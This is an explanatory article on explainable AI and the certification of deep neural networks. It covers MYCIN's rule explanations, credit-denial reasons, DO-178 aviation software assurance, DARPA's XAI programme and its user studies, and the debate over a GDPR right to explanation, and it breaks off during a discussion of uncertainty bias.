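# Explainable AI and the certification of deep neural networks

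## Opaque networks, explanation and certification before 2015

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that aims to make artificial intelligence systems give people usable accounts of their decisions and behaviour. Most of it concerns deep neural networks, which are models made of many layers of simple units, with numerical parameters learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Deep networks recognise images, score loan applications and help to steer vehicles, yet their builders cannot tell from the trained parameters why a network made a particular decision. This hardly matters in a photo app, but it matters a good deal where the law obliges someone to give reasons or where a product needs certification, a formal finding by an authorised body that it meets stated requirements.

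The obligations to explain decisions and to certify software are both older than deep learning. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to state their reasons for refusing credit, and aircraft software has had its own assurance standard since 1982. The people who devised these practices had in mind systems with explicitly written rules.

### How training produces an opaque model

A lender might want to predict which applicants will repay, and an aircraft maker might want to find the runway in camera images during approach. The lender has records of past borrowers' incomes, years in work, missed payments, and whether they repaid. The aircraft maker has photographs on which people have marked the corners of the runway. Either company could train a deep network on these data without writing any rules about good borrowers or runways.

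Each unit of such a network multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function f, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ … xₙ, weights w₁ … wₙ and constant b outputs f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). One layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a probability of repayment or the positions of four corners in the image.

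The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the network's answer with the recorded one, and computes the loss L, a single number that grows with the error. It then uses calculus to find how fast the loss would change if each weight alone changed. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After many such steps the answers become good, and the developers usually freeze the weights.

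This procedure adjusts the weights together to lower the loss, without giving any of them a meaning. No weight in the lender's network stands for "missed payments count against you". Missed payments may lower one applicant's score sharply and another's barely at all, depending on everything else in the file. The runway network is even harder to interpret, because its inputs are the brightness values of single pixels, and one pixel means nothing by itself. An engineer can check every multiplication and still not know why the network placed the runway where it did. A model is called opaque, or a black box, when a person cannot follow its route from input to output, even with full access to it.

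In 2016, Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity. Goodman and Flaxman restate them as barriers to transparency in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. The first is secrecy, where a company or public body deliberately hides its decision procedure. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people could not read the code if they had it. The third is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the scale and style of human reasoning. A court can order a lender to disclose its model, and an expert can explain code to a lay person, but neither remedy resolves the mismatch, because the expert cannot follow the computation either.

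### What explanation used to mean

Early AI programs mostly reasoned with explicit rules, so explaining a program could be as simple as showing its rules. The standard example is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on infections. Its rule 009 was roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, of strength 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. Specialists supplied the rules, and programmers stored them in LISP, a programming language, using a library of 60 building blocks. Each block had a template, so the program could turn any rule into English.

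Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN prompts a physician to enter whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN prints Rule 037, marking the conditions already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen) and the one not yet established. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule assigns the organism to a particular family of bacteria with strength 0.8. A second WHY brings up the rule that needs this conclusion. HOW works in the other direction. The physician picks an established fact, and MYCIN shows the rule that produced it or, for the stain result, notes that the physician typed it in. MYCIN generates these explanations from a record, kept during the session, of every goal it pursued and every rule it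 tried.

MYCIN's explanation feature began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective from the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, and the team then saw that an English version would help physicians too. In a later survey of 200 physicians, respondents ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a clinical advice program.

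MYCIN's explanations had high faithfulness, meaning that they closely matched what the program computed, because the rule on the screen was the rule it had just applied. But the rules left out the medical mechanism that explains why a premise supports its conclusion. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes this as a severe limitation for students, who do not already know the medicine. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha similarly conclude that summaries of early symbolic systems' inner workings were not enough for users, and that the systems proved too brittle for the real world.

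Explanations in consumer credit had a different purpose and required much less detail. In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. The Senate committee expected this requirement to discourage discrimination, teach people where their credit standing fell short, and let them correct mistakes.

Two court cases show how little or how much that could require. In 1980, Terry Fischl applied to finance $12,000 of the price of a BMW, and General Motors' finance company refused, saying that his "credit references are insufficient". Its staff had objected that his credit history was short and that he had never kept up payments of comparable size. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit found the stated reason misleading, or at best too vague, because Fischl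 could not use it to improve his application or to spot errors, which his credit report did contain.

J.C. Penney refused Sara Higgins a store card in 1984. She learned that her points score was too low and that the factors that had hurt it most were delinquent history, type of bank accounts, and type of credit references. She objected that nobody had told her that a checking account scored better than a savings account. In *Higgins v. JC Penney, Inc* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri said the question was close but ruled for the store. Federal Reserve rules let a lender name a factor without describing how or why it counted, and the judge wrote that the store would probably have lost without those rules.

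The points system made such letters easy to write. A scorecard adds up the points awarded for each factor, so anyone can see how much each one contributed to the total. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the credit rules, describes one way to choose the reasons, which is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 30 points for bank accounts and the applicant gets 10. If no other factor has a shortfall as large as 20, "type of bank accounts" is listed first.

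Scorecards and short rule lists are interpretable models, simple enough that a person can follow their actual computation. A deep network trained on the same credit files has no column of points to compare, because the effect of each factor depends on the rest. Its owner can still send a letter listing four reasons, but it is much harder to establish whether those are the real reasons.

### What certification used to mean

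*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes certification as scrutiny of an argument that evidence about a system justifies claims about its safety. In aviation, the argument starts with the whole aircraft. Engineers list the ways its functions could fail, including by doing the wrong thing, and grade each failure condition by its consequences. The worst grade, catastrophic, normally means several deaths and the loss of the aircraft.

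The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure produce one. The FAA's guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), quantifies "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. The figure applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. Rushby derives it from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 conditions, and none of them should occur in the life of the fleet. Each may therefore have a probability of about 1 in 10⁷ × 100, or 10⁻⁹, per hour. An older argument from accident records gives the same number. The FAA treats it as a guideline,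 and meeting it provides some of the necessary evidence but not necessarily all.

Software does not wear out, so engineers cannot calculate such a probability from a wear rate, and direct testing cannot demonstrate one so small. Authorities instead ask for evidence that the software is correct. They use DO-178, first issued in 1982 and now in its third revision, DO-178C. Its predecessor, DO-178B, sorted software into five levels by the harm a failure could do. Developers had to meet 66 objectives at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, and 28 at Level D. Rushby points out that the target is a rate of failure while the objectives concern correctness, and that it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer by a given factor. This conundrum had received little attention.

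Much of the evidence consists of tracing requirements to code and tests. Suppose the software must sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer writes a few lines that compare the altitude with 500 feet and check the gear. The project's records link the requirement to those lines and to tests on either side of the limit, with the gear up and down. An auditor can follow these links from any requirement to the code that implements it, or from a line of code back to its purpose.

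At Level A, the tests must also meet a demanding measure of how thoroughly they exercise the decisions in the code. Developers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Rushby sees three purposes in this arrangement. It makes testing thorough, and it forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, because tests derived from less detailed requirements would miss branches. It also exposes code that no requirement calls for, which might run and have unintended effects.

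### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The aircraft maker can write a top-level requirement that its runway camera report the runway's position, to a stated accuracy, whenever the runway is in view. In the ordinary process, engineers would then refine that requirement until a programmer could code it. They can't do so here, because nobody can define a runway by its pixel values. The labelled photographs supply the definition instead, so the requirement is partly given by examples. If none of them shows a runway under snow, the requirement has a gap that appears in no document. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, makes the same point that the intended behaviour emerges implicitly from training, whereas a conventional project would state explicitly what the system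 shall do.

The next link also fails, because no single weight or line of code corresponds to any part of the requirement. The camera system contains ordinary code that loads the image and carries out the multiplications and additions, and developers can trace and test this code in the usual way. But the same code would run a network that finds cats, and it is the weights that make this one find runways.

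Coverage then stops being informative. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all the units of a network to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. One photograph of a runway in good weather would be enough. Coverage then serves none of the three purposes that Rushby identified, because the score is no longer evidence of thorough testing or detailed requirements, and it cannot reveal behaviour that nobody asked for.

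Even a network that does well on the test photographs may not do as well in unfamiliar conditions. It may also behave slightly differently on the small computer in the aircraft than on the machines that trained it. A joint industry review, published in the United States as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), compared the existing aerospace standards with the way developers build machine-learning systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it concluded the traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own.

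### Three questions that need different evidence

Complaints about black boxes often combine three separate questions: whether anyone can explain a decision to the person it affects, whether an expert can understand the model, and whether the developer can show that the system is safe. The older cases show that these questions can have different answers. Higgins received her reasons without seeing the scorecard, which the store's own analysts could presumably read. A physician could follow every rule in MYCIN, but a rule could be easy to follow and still be bad medicine. Airline passengers get no account of how the autopilot reaches its decisions, and they do not need one for the software to be safe. A good answer to one question is therefore weak evidence on the others, and an explainable system is not necessarily safe.

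The right to explanation is a person's legal claim to be told why an automated decision about them came out as it did. For an opaque model, this usually has to be a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. A feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each input feature a number for its share in the output, such as −0.20 for missed payments and +0.05 for income. A counterfactual explanation states which change in the input would have changed the decision, for example that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $4,000 higher. Goodman and Flaxman say that any adequate explanation should at least relate input features to predictions, so that one can ask which features matter most, or whether belonging to a minority makes approval less likely. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it is not automatically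 faithful to it, unlike the explanations MYCIN gave by printing its own rules.

An expert may want far more detail about the model than the applicant. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) likewise distinguishes in its guidance between explainability for engineers and auditors, who need to trace and justify a model's behaviour, and explainability for pilots and air traffic controllers, who need timely information they can act on.

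In safety engineering, the operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system is specified to work. For the runway camera, it might be daylight approaches to paved runways, within a certain distance and without snow. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a given set, for instance that no slight change of brightness in a particular photograph can shift the reported runway position by more than a few pixels. Learning assurance is EASA's term for planned evidence that data, training and testing give a model adequate performance; the agency's definition requires confidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". Outside aviation, EU product law uses conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider or an outside body shows that a product meets the law before sale.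 None of these definitions requires that a person be able to follow the network's computation.

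## DARPA's programme and the tests of explanations on people, 2015–2021

DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted explanations for people who would work alongside AI systems every day. An intelligence analyst whose software flags a video clip has to decide whether to report it, and a drone operator has to decide which missions to leave to the machine. Both must judge each time whether the system is right, whereas a rejected borrower asks about one past decision.

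Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, wrote that the programme aimed to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The goal was appropriate trust rather than more trust, meaning that users would follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA counted a system as explainable if it could explain its reasons to a user, show its strengths and weaknesses, and give the user some idea of what it would do in future. MYCIN's WHY command had given reasons for a single step, but DARPA also wanted users to learn when a system as a whole was likely to fail. According to Gunning and Aha, the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because it wanted research on the psychology of explanation as well as new kinds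 of model.

The research covered two challenge areas. In data analytics, a system classifies events in large collections of video, images and text, and an analyst decides which of its recommendations to pursue and which to dismiss as false alarms. In autonomy, a system learns to carry out missions in a simulator through reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). An operator reviews what it did and why, then decides which future tasks to delegate to it.

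DARPA launched the programme in May 2017 and planned to run it for four years. Developers had 18 months to demonstrate their systems on problems of their own choosing, followed by 30 months of government evaluations. Gunning had told bidders to expect 8 to 12 teams, each costing roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA chose 11 teams, of which five worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy, and three on both.

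A separate team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) studied how people explain things to one another and what makes an explanation good. One member, William Clancey, had worked on MYCIN's explanations four decades earlier. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, he describes the group's job as formulating psychological models of explanation and presenting them to AI researchers.

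### Three strategies and a notional graph

DARPA sorted the technical work into three strategies. One of them, deep explanation, modifies the deep network so that it learns features people can name or produces explanations along with its answers. Raytheon BBN Technologies used this strategy in a system that answers questions about images. Its researchers matched individual units in the network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. If those units respond strongly to a picture, the system can report that the object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. It can also highlight the relevant parts of the picture and retrieve similar cases from the training data.

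The interpretable-models strategy uses a model with a more readable structure from the start. A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas worked with tractable probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. The team demonstrated its system by recognising activities in cooking videos with text descriptions. Users could explore the model, correct it and add their own background knowledge.

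Model induction is a post-hoc strategy that leaves the original model unchanged, runs experiments on it, and infers a simpler model that approximates its behaviour. Charles River Analytics applied it to a network that detects pedestrians. The company's software searches the network for signs of concepts that a user has defined, then includes or removes each concept and records how the output changes. From these results it builds a model of cause and effect, which an interface presents to the user as a narrative. DARPA listed the project under model induction, although the search for concepts looks inside the network.

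Gunning's briefing also contained a graph of prediction accuracy against explainability that became well known. It shows deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees as the reverse. DARPA labelled the graph "notional", meaning that it illustrates an idea and does not plot measurements, and kept the label in its slides from the end of the programme. Gunning and Aha say the tension between performance and explainability seems inherent. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later disputed the trade-off altogether.

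One of the programme's projects fits the graph badly. A Berkeley team used an explanation algorithm to check whether a network was basing its decision on the same kind of visual evidence as in training. When the evidence did not match, the method could correct the network's first answer. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

### How the programme measured an explanation

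Gunning and Aha argue that the only real test of explanations is whether they help the people using them, though scoring them by computer would be convenient. The Naval Research Laboratory acted as independent evaluator and, with IHMC's help, wrote a framework with four conditions for the teams' experiments. Some participants would use the explainable system with its explanations switched on, and others with them switched off. A third condition offered partial explanations, to show which elements mattered, and a control condition used a state-of-the-art system with no explanation features.

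Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates their effect. The control condition, an ordinary opaque system, is needed because a team might make its model easier to explain by making it worse. Users could then do better with explanations than without them, yet still do worse than with the opaque system.

The framework measured several things:

- **Satisfaction** was the user's own rating of how clear, complete and useful the explanation was.
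- **Mental model** meant the user's understanding of the system, including the ability to predict what it would do in new situations.
- **Task performance** was success at the job the system was there to support.
- **Trust and reliance** covered whether the user knew when to accept a recommendation and when to doubt it.

The 2016 plan also offered "extra credit" if users could identify and correct the system's errors. IHMC's model links the measures in a chain in which a good explanation improves the user's mental model, which improves performance and leads to appropriate trust. Each link is a hypothesis that experiments can test, and several turned out to be weak.

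### The programme's own results

Turek's 2021 DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, give a total of 12,700 participants. About 10,800 took part alone, typically on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 1,900 took part with a researcher's guidance.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that did not. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for the user to need help. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly useful in unusual cases. The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could also hinder users. Turek gives no effect sizes and cites a report on the first phase, dated May 2019, so it is hard to tell how large the effects were or how much the later evaluations added.

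Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that looked for pneumothorax, or air trapped around the lung, in chest images and explained its readings by showing radiologists similar examples from its training data. Turek reports that the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. This is a success on the mental-model measure, but it also shows that radiologists can understand a system and still get the diagnosis wrong.

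Another Berkeley project let users give a driving system advice as written rules. This improved their trust significantly more than explanations alone did. Turek also credits the advice with making the simulated car safer, which matters more because trust by itself could be misplaced.

### Oregon State's after-action reviews

The team at Oregon State University published the fullest account of how its ideas changed during its experiments, *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). The paper begins with a study in which 124 people watched an AI agent play a simple strategy game where it had to choose which of four quadrants to attack. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's choice. A second group saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each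 option, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

Each person predicted 14 of the agent's decisions, then described how they thought it worked. Only the group with both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with none. Predictions were erratic in every group, and nobody showed signs of improving with practice. In a later study with 69 participants, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warned that the usual ways of scoring such predictions can mislead. A simple right-or-wrong score, for instance, gives a guess at the agent's close second choice the same mark as a wild guess.

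Dodge and colleagues suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because it lacked a coherent model of its game. For a version of the game StarCraft II, they built a new agent that predicts the results of possible moves and searches through them before acting, as a chess program does. Users could inspect the tree of moves it had considered. In a study of 22 students, the 11 who could see the agent looking ahead made 48 remarks about its reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw only a single step. The study was small and qualitative, and the number of remarks is weak evidence of whether they were correct.

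The researchers noticed that the students were spending much of their effort working out how to use the explanations. They therefore borrowed the US Army's after-action review, in which soldiers go over what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen, and why. In the version for AI, users first say what the agent should do, and then see its move. They describe what it did, examine the explanation, and write down what they have learned.

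In the final experiment, all participants received the explanations, but only half used the review procedure. The participants knew strategy games well and had no background in AI. They were asked to find flaws in the agent's reasoning, and the researchers had identified ten. People using the procedure filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, against 6.3 for the others, and a larger share of their reports described real flaws. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, calculate that people using the procedure were almost six times as likely as the others to find any particular flaw.

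This is among the programme's strongest positive results, but it concerns the procedure. Everyone had the explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much they contributed. Some of the benefit may come from making people commit to an opinion before they see the machine's output. Dodge and colleagues came to regard explanation as a kind of teaching, which involves more than providing the material.

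### Clear models and overpriced apartments

Researchers outside the programme meanwhile tested an assumption behind much of it, that people who can see how a model works will be better at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments run at Microsoft Research with 3,800 people. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevented them from choosing hypotheses to fit the results.

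Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to five groups. One group had no model. The other four saw a model that used either two or eight features and was shown either with its formula or as a black box. These four groups saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour between them had to come from how the model was presented.

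The models were simple sums. The two-feature version started with a fixed figure and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This formula was the model, so anyone who saw it had a perfectly faithful explanation. If people fail to benefit from seeing it, an inaccurate explanation cannot be the reason.

People who saw the clear two-feature model were much better at guessing what it would predict. But they were no more inclined to follow it than people given the eight-feature black box, even though following it would have improved their results. On ordinary apartments, participants who adjusted the model's predictions made them less accurate on average.

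The researchers put two unusual apartments at the end. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although few buyers would pay that. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003; chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in a thousand). The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

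In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw any model, and the harm from transparency disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with the clear model again corrected it less than people with the opaque one. With the warning, both groups corrected the model more, and the difference between them essentially vanished.

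The participants were lay people paid a small flat fee to judge apartments, and an estate agent might have noticed three bathrooms immediately. The experiments also showed a benefit of transparency. The researchers knew which apartments would fool the model because they could read its formula and see how much weight it gave to bathrooms. Although the formula misled users during the task, it allowed experts to find the model's weak point beforehand. Finding such a weak point in an opaque network would have taken much more work.

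### Explanations of wrong advice

By 2020 a number of studies had concluded that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was more accurate alone than people were with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone identified 51.1% correctly, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Explanations can look useful in such a study merely because they persuade people to defer to the more accurate AI.

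Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The researchers offered a bonus for high scores, which people judging reviews could not earn by copying the AI.

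The comparison group saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, such as "62.7%". Other groups also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases, chosen either by LIME, a popular post-hoc method, or by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, they were short written arguments based on a test-preparation book.

On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding LIME's highlights for the recommended answer gave 88%, a difference easily explained by chance. The pattern was the same on the other two tasks, and explanations chosen by a person did no better than LIME's.

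Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, because they made people more likely to accept the advice either way. These two effects cancelled out in the averages. The researchers also tried an adaptive version that showed arguments for both answers when the AI was unsure. It made people less inclined to follow doubtful advice, but that helps only if they can then find the right answer, and their final answers did not improve significantly.

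This seems to contradict Turek's finding that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. An exception on book reviews may partly explain the discrepancy. There, explaining the AI's recommendation raised accuracy by 5% in the cases where the AI was wrong. People working alone got most of these cases right, so participants may have learned to discount the AI's arguments. An explanation can expose an error to someone who already knows enough to recognise it, but it gives anyone else another reason to agree with the AI.

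A developer who measured only user satisfaction would have missed all this. Among people judging beer reviews, 70% of those given adaptive explanations chosen by a researcher found the AI's help useful, against 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. In the apartment experiment, people expressed more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but they followed both equally closely.

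Studies from 2025 and 2026 refine the earlier findings without reversing them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments, on detecting deceptive text and judging the sentiment of reviews. In the deception study, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. In the sentiment study they barely helped, because they gave people almost no new information. Developers could check for this in advance by observing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise concludes that the best form of support depends on the task. It also recommends measuring whether people recover from the AI's errors, as well as how confident they feel.

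Large language models, which can write fluent arguments for almost any answer, have not solved the problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations of varying persuasiveness. People who saw them took longer to decide and were not meaningfully more accurate. Their reliance on the AI increased, at least as much when its predictions were wrong as when they were right. The paper compares this with a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often help no more than the AI's prediction alone.

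### How rarely researchers test on people

Few papers on explainable AI include experiments like these. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian at MIT Lincoln Laboratory to find 18,254 papers on the subject. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" and read the 253 papers that matched. Of these, 128 included a test of the method on people, which is 0.7% of all the papers found. Another 109 did not, and 16 were off topic. The laboratory's news report gives 126 papers with such tests, not 128, and the same percentage.

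The figure is almost certainly too low. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, and the search terms omit "user study", probably the most common name for such an experiment. Bansal and colleagues call their experiments "user studies", and nothing in their abstract matches the search. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are imprecise but note that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had evaluated a method with users. The true share may well be closer to one in five, but most claims of explainability would still be untested on anyone.

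The existing tests are often poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many recruited students to stand in for doctors or pilots, and some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

### What the programme delivered

DARPA wanted explanations to help people understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems, and the evidence for these three goals is uneven. There is reasonable evidence that explanations can help people understand a system, at least in the sense of describing it or predicting its output. The evidence on appropriate trust is much weaker, because explanations often increased people's agreement with both good and bad advice. On management, the Oregon State experiments showed that people without AI training can find faults in an agent if they have a disciplined way to look for them. DARPA also deserves credit for insisting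 on experiments with people, which were mostly absent from the field.

Certification was not one of the programme's measures. Turek lists regulators among the possible users of explanations and includes regulatory review on a notional timeline from early concept to working system. But the evaluation framework scored what users thought, understood and did, and none of those scores shows that a product meets a safety requirement. The search for faults in the StarCraft agent comes closest to such evidence, and Khanna and colleagues imagine a test pilot using the same procedure to decide when to override an aircraft's AI. The pilot might find many flaws that way, but an aviation authority would also want to know how often the remaining ones could cause an accident.

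## The dispute over a right to explanation in EU law, 2016–2018

DARPA could fund the development of explainable systems but could not require it. In the same years, some researchers came to believe that the European Union had made explanation a legal duty. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, to apply from May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive that each member state had written into its own law. As a regulation, the GDPR applies directly throughout the Union. Whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation depended on a few phrases in four articles and one paragraph of the preamble.

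### The provisions on automated decisions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The preamble's examples are the refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

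A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must provide safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene, to express a view, and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also provide safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them, and the article does not mention explanation anywhere.

Brkan, in *Do Algorithms Rule the World?*, compares Article 22 to a Swiss cheese with giant holes. Even the exception for decisions necessary for a contract is unclear. A lender has to assess an applicant's risk before agreeing to a loan, but it could ask an employee to do so, so automation is never strictly necessary. Brkan therefore expects "necessary" to mean something closer to "enabling". It is also unclear whether people must invoke the right or companies must observe it unprompted. Brkan prefers to read Article 22 as a prohibition, because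 otherwise a company could make automated decisions, without any safeguards, about everyone who did not object.

Articles 13 to 15 each require a company to disclose that it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. The company must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing for the person concerned. Article 13 applies when the company collects data from that person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks.

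Only Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, mentions the right to an explanation by name. It lists almost the same safeguards as Article 22 and adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". But recitals are not legally binding. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule".

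### Goodman and Flaxman's reading

Goodman and Flaxman, both at Oxford, brought these provisions to the attention of machine-learning researchers in 2016. They noted that Article 22 requires safeguards but does not spell out what these involve beyond human intervention. Articles 13 and 14 require "meaningful information", so they also asked what it would take to explain an algorithm's decision. They argued that a person must be able to articulate and understand the trained model, and that the company would have to say, at a minimum, how input features relate to predictions.

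Goodman and Flaxman compared the law with Burrell's three barriers to transparency. Article 13 goes some way towards overcoming the first, secrecy, because companies must tell people when and why they collect data. Article 12 addresses the second, technical illiteracy, by requiring communication in "concise, intelligible and easily accessible form". The third barrier, the mismatch between high-dimensional mathematics and human reasoning, remained, and they thought deep networks posed perhaps the biggest challenge. They saw promise in methods that estimate each input's influence by running experiments on a model from outside.

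The question was urgent because the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater. The 1995 directive had set no maximum fine. Goodman and Flaxman also wrote that the GDPR would apply to any company processing EU residents' data, wherever it was based. This slightly overstates Article 3, which covers a company with no establishment in the EU only if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. An American lender with European customers would still have to comply.

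Goodman and Flaxman changed their claim between versions of their paper. Selbst and Powles write in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that the original workshop paper relied on Recital 71 and that Goodman and Flaxman later switched to Articles 13 and 14, presumably because recitals are not binding. According to the abstract of the August 2016 version, the law "will also effectively create" a right to explanation of an algorithmic decision "made about" a person. In the final version, the law "may" create such a right, and only for decisions that significantly affect the person, a narrower wording that fits Article 22 better.

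Articles 13 and 14 require information about the logic involved in automated decision-making. Goodman and Flaxman inferred from this that individual decisions must be explained, but they did not show that information about the logic includes such an explanation. Most of the later dispute was about this inference.

### Discrimination and the meaning of sensitive data

Goodman and Flaxman made a second argument for explanations, which received little attention in the legal debate. Article 22 restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, and Recital 71 calls for measures to prevent discriminatory effects. Sensitive data under Article 9 includes data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health or sexual orientation.

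On a minimal interpretation, the restriction covers only variables that record such facts directly. A lender could delete the column for ethnic origin and keep using postcodes. If a minority is concentrated in certain districts, the model's decisions would still, in effect, depend on ethnicity. A maximal interpretation extends the restriction to every variable correlated with a sensitive one, but the lender may then have to discard most of its useful data, because a variable such as a postcode can both reveal race and carry legitimate information about defaults. Finding all the correlations in a very large dataset may also be impossible. Goodman and Flaxman concluded that the rule is ineffective under the minimal interpretation and infeasible under the maximal one.

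Article 9 gives the maximal interpretation some support because it covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, and a postcode can reveal ethnicity, though only with some probability. The GDPR does not specify how strong the connection must be. Goodman and Flaxman also counted finances among the sensitive categories, although Article 9 does not include them.

### How a cautious lender can exclude a minority

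Removing sensitive variables may not be enough, even when it is practical. Goodman and Flaxman illustrated this with a simulation of what they called uncertainty bias, in which an algorithm disfavours a group because it has less data about that group.

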